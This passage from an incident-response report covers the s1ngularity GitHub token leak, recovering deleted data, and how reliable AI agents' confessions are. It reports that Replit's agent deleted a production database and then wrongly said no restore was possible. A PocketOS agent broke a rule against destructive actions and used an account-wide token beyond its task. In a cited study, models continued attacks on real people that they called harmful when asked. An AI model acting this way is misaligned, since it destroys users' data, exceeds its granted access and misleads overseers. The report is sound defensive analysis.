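After the s1ngularity attack of August 2025, GitHub took down the public repositories that contained the stolen secrets. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* found that almost 90% of the GitHub tokens in those repositories still worked more than 24 hours after the takedown, and almost 80% still worked by the evening of 29 August. GitHub then revoked the tokens in bulk, which left about 5% working.

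The owners acted slowly, probably because many didn't know about the theft. GitHub could revoke their tokens without finding each owner or waiting for a reply. An organisation that has leaked many credentials should therefore contact the services that issued them as well as its own staff.

Because the response was slow, attackers were able to use stolen tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public, from at least 480 accounts. Wiz found thousands of working credentials in those repositories, so the first leak led to a second. On 31 August, after the bulk revocation, two more compromised accounts began publishing over 500 repositories that belonged to one organisation. GitHub's revocation also didn't cover credentials issued by other companies. When Wiz wrote its analysis, almost 100 of the npm tokens from the first leak, over 40%, still worked.

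Leaked credentials that still work after the first few days can keep working for years. Of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as working in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% a year later. These figures include many leaks that never made the news, so the owners of those secrets had less reason to act than the victims of a famous attack. An organisation should assume that a leaked credential works until a test shows otherwise, however old the leak is.

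### Leaks that company logs don't show

Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations affected by s1ngularity, and the vast majority said this was the first they had heard of it. As with PixelLeak, many of the leaks were in developers' personal accounts, which an organisation's GitHub log doesn't cover. The Nx maintainers left warnings in the repositories that held the stolen data, but these didn't reach the right people at the victims' employers.

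A company's logs can still show what happened after a leak, even if the leak was in an account the company couldn't monitor. Wiz recommends checking for a user who copied many repositories in a short time, and for an entry showing that GitHub's staff cancelled a credential's access to the organisation. Such an entry would mean that someone's token had leaked.

When files leak, responders have to search employees' personal accounts from the start, and any forks and published packages. Glow also advises checking gists (short files that GitHub users share by link), asking anyone with a copy to delete it, and replacing any credential readable in an image.

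Deleting a repository quickly can make it harder to find out who saw it, so somebody should first save its address, the date it became public and a list of its forks. This takes only a few minutes, and sensitive data, such as a file of patients' names, shouldn't stay public any longer than that while the investigation continues.

### Restoring deleted data

After Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database in July 2025, it told him the data could not be restored. It claimed that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, didn't cover databases. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's later post: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

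Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that users could restore a whole project with one click. He also said that the agent hadn't had access to the right internal documents, according to LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025). The agent more likely gave a confident answer without reliable information about the feature than deliberately lied, although many people called the answer a lie.

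The hosting company is a much better source on whether data has survived, but its answer depends on how the agent deleted it. In a Railway support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data inside a database asked for the same help as PocketOS. Railway replied that the two cases were very different, because the PocketOS agent had deleted a whole volume and Railway keeps safeguards against that. Recovery may also be possible only for a limited time. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on its Core plan get seven days of history for a production database, so a company that spends a week arguing about the cause could lose the chance to restore its data.

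Restoring can also destroy evidence. According to Replit documentation from the time of the incident, quoted by The Stack, a rollback also affected "AI conversation context". A customer who restored the database immediately might have lost the record of why the agent deleted it. Responders should export the conversation first and, where the host allows it, restore into a separate copy, leaving the damaged system as it is. They also need to finish revoking credentials before the restored system goes live, or the same agent could delete the database again.

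### What an agent's confession is worth

News reports and users treated what the agents wrote in the Replit and PocketOS cases as confessions. According to Fortune, Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked when database queries came back empty, and it called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". Crane published the PocketOS agent's answer in full and described it as "the agent on the record, in writing".

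Both texts were replies to angry users. Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin even asked the agent for a grovelling apology letter to Replit's support team. A model that is told the database is gone and asked for an apology will tend to express remorse, whatever caused the deletion. "Panicked" is a natural word in a human apology, but it doesn't help an engineer work out what to repair. The claim about empty queries is more useful because the engineer can check it against the database's log.

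The model also has no record of how it made its decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model generates an explanation by the same process as any other output, without access to information about how it produced the output it is explaining. If the session is still open, the model can reread its earlier commands and notes and may summarize them fairly, but an investigator can also read them directly.

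Parts of the PocketOS confession can be checked against other records:

| What the agent wrote | What could confirm it |
|---|---|
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | The user's messages in the session record |
| It had a rule against destructive git commands | Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's project settings |
| It hadn't read Railway's documentation | The list of files and pages it opened |
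| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Anything it wrote before the deletion, though this would still be indirect evidence |

The confession that Crane published also omits one of the most important facts, that the agent took an account-wide token from an unrelated file. It describes guessing and breaking rules, so someone who relied on it might add a rule against guessing and leave the token on the disk.

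An agent that can state a rule after an incident may not have considered it before acting. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this gap after Mythos 5 targeted real people during a UK government test. The researchers recreated the situation in a simulation and added evidence that the target was a real person. They then let models continue the task, and separately asked them about the target. Six of the seven models compared often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on how the question was asked, and a simpler question produced clear evidence of a gap in only three models. The questions concerned a planned action, not a past one, but the results show that a model can answer a direct question correctly without acting on the answer.

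Models may still have some knowledge of themselves. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models to predict their own behaviour, and found that the predictions changed with the behaviour even though the training answers stayed the same. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring a model's description of itself to be both accurate and caused by the thing it describes. Its first experiment suggests that researchers may be able to tell such descriptions from unfounded ones. The experiment was a proof of concept using specially trained versions of an open model, so it can't yet settle whether a commercial agent's confession is true.

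An investigator who questions the agent should ask several copies of the session the same neutral questions, such as which files it opened before the deletion. If the copies give different motives, none of those motives is reliable enough to include in a report.

### Notifying people and publishing an account

People affected by an incident need to know anything they can act on, even if the cause is still unknown. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July 2026 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and contacted Hugging Face the next day to have exposed credentials replaced, before it had concluded that its own agents were probably behind the intrusion. It told Hugging Face of that conclusion later that day and the public on 21 July. Legal deadlines may also require a notice before the investigation is complete.

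A public account of an incident can wait a little longer if it would help people find data that is still exposed. Glow began contacting organisations about PixelLeak on 9 September and published its findings on 29 September, which gave them almost three weeks to take the images down.

Cline's post-mortem is a good model for an account of an incident. It includes the times, the affected version, the steps users should take, and the failed revocation. It also explains how Cline checked its other releases, so readers can judge how much the checks would have caught. Staff compared every file in each published npm package with the source code, and traced each version in the VS Code stores to an authorised run of the release system.

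Early statements mislead when people present assumptions as facts, as Crane did about the backups. Cline's message to Khan on 11 February would have been accurate if the company had written that it had deleted a token but had not yet tested whether the exposed one still worked.
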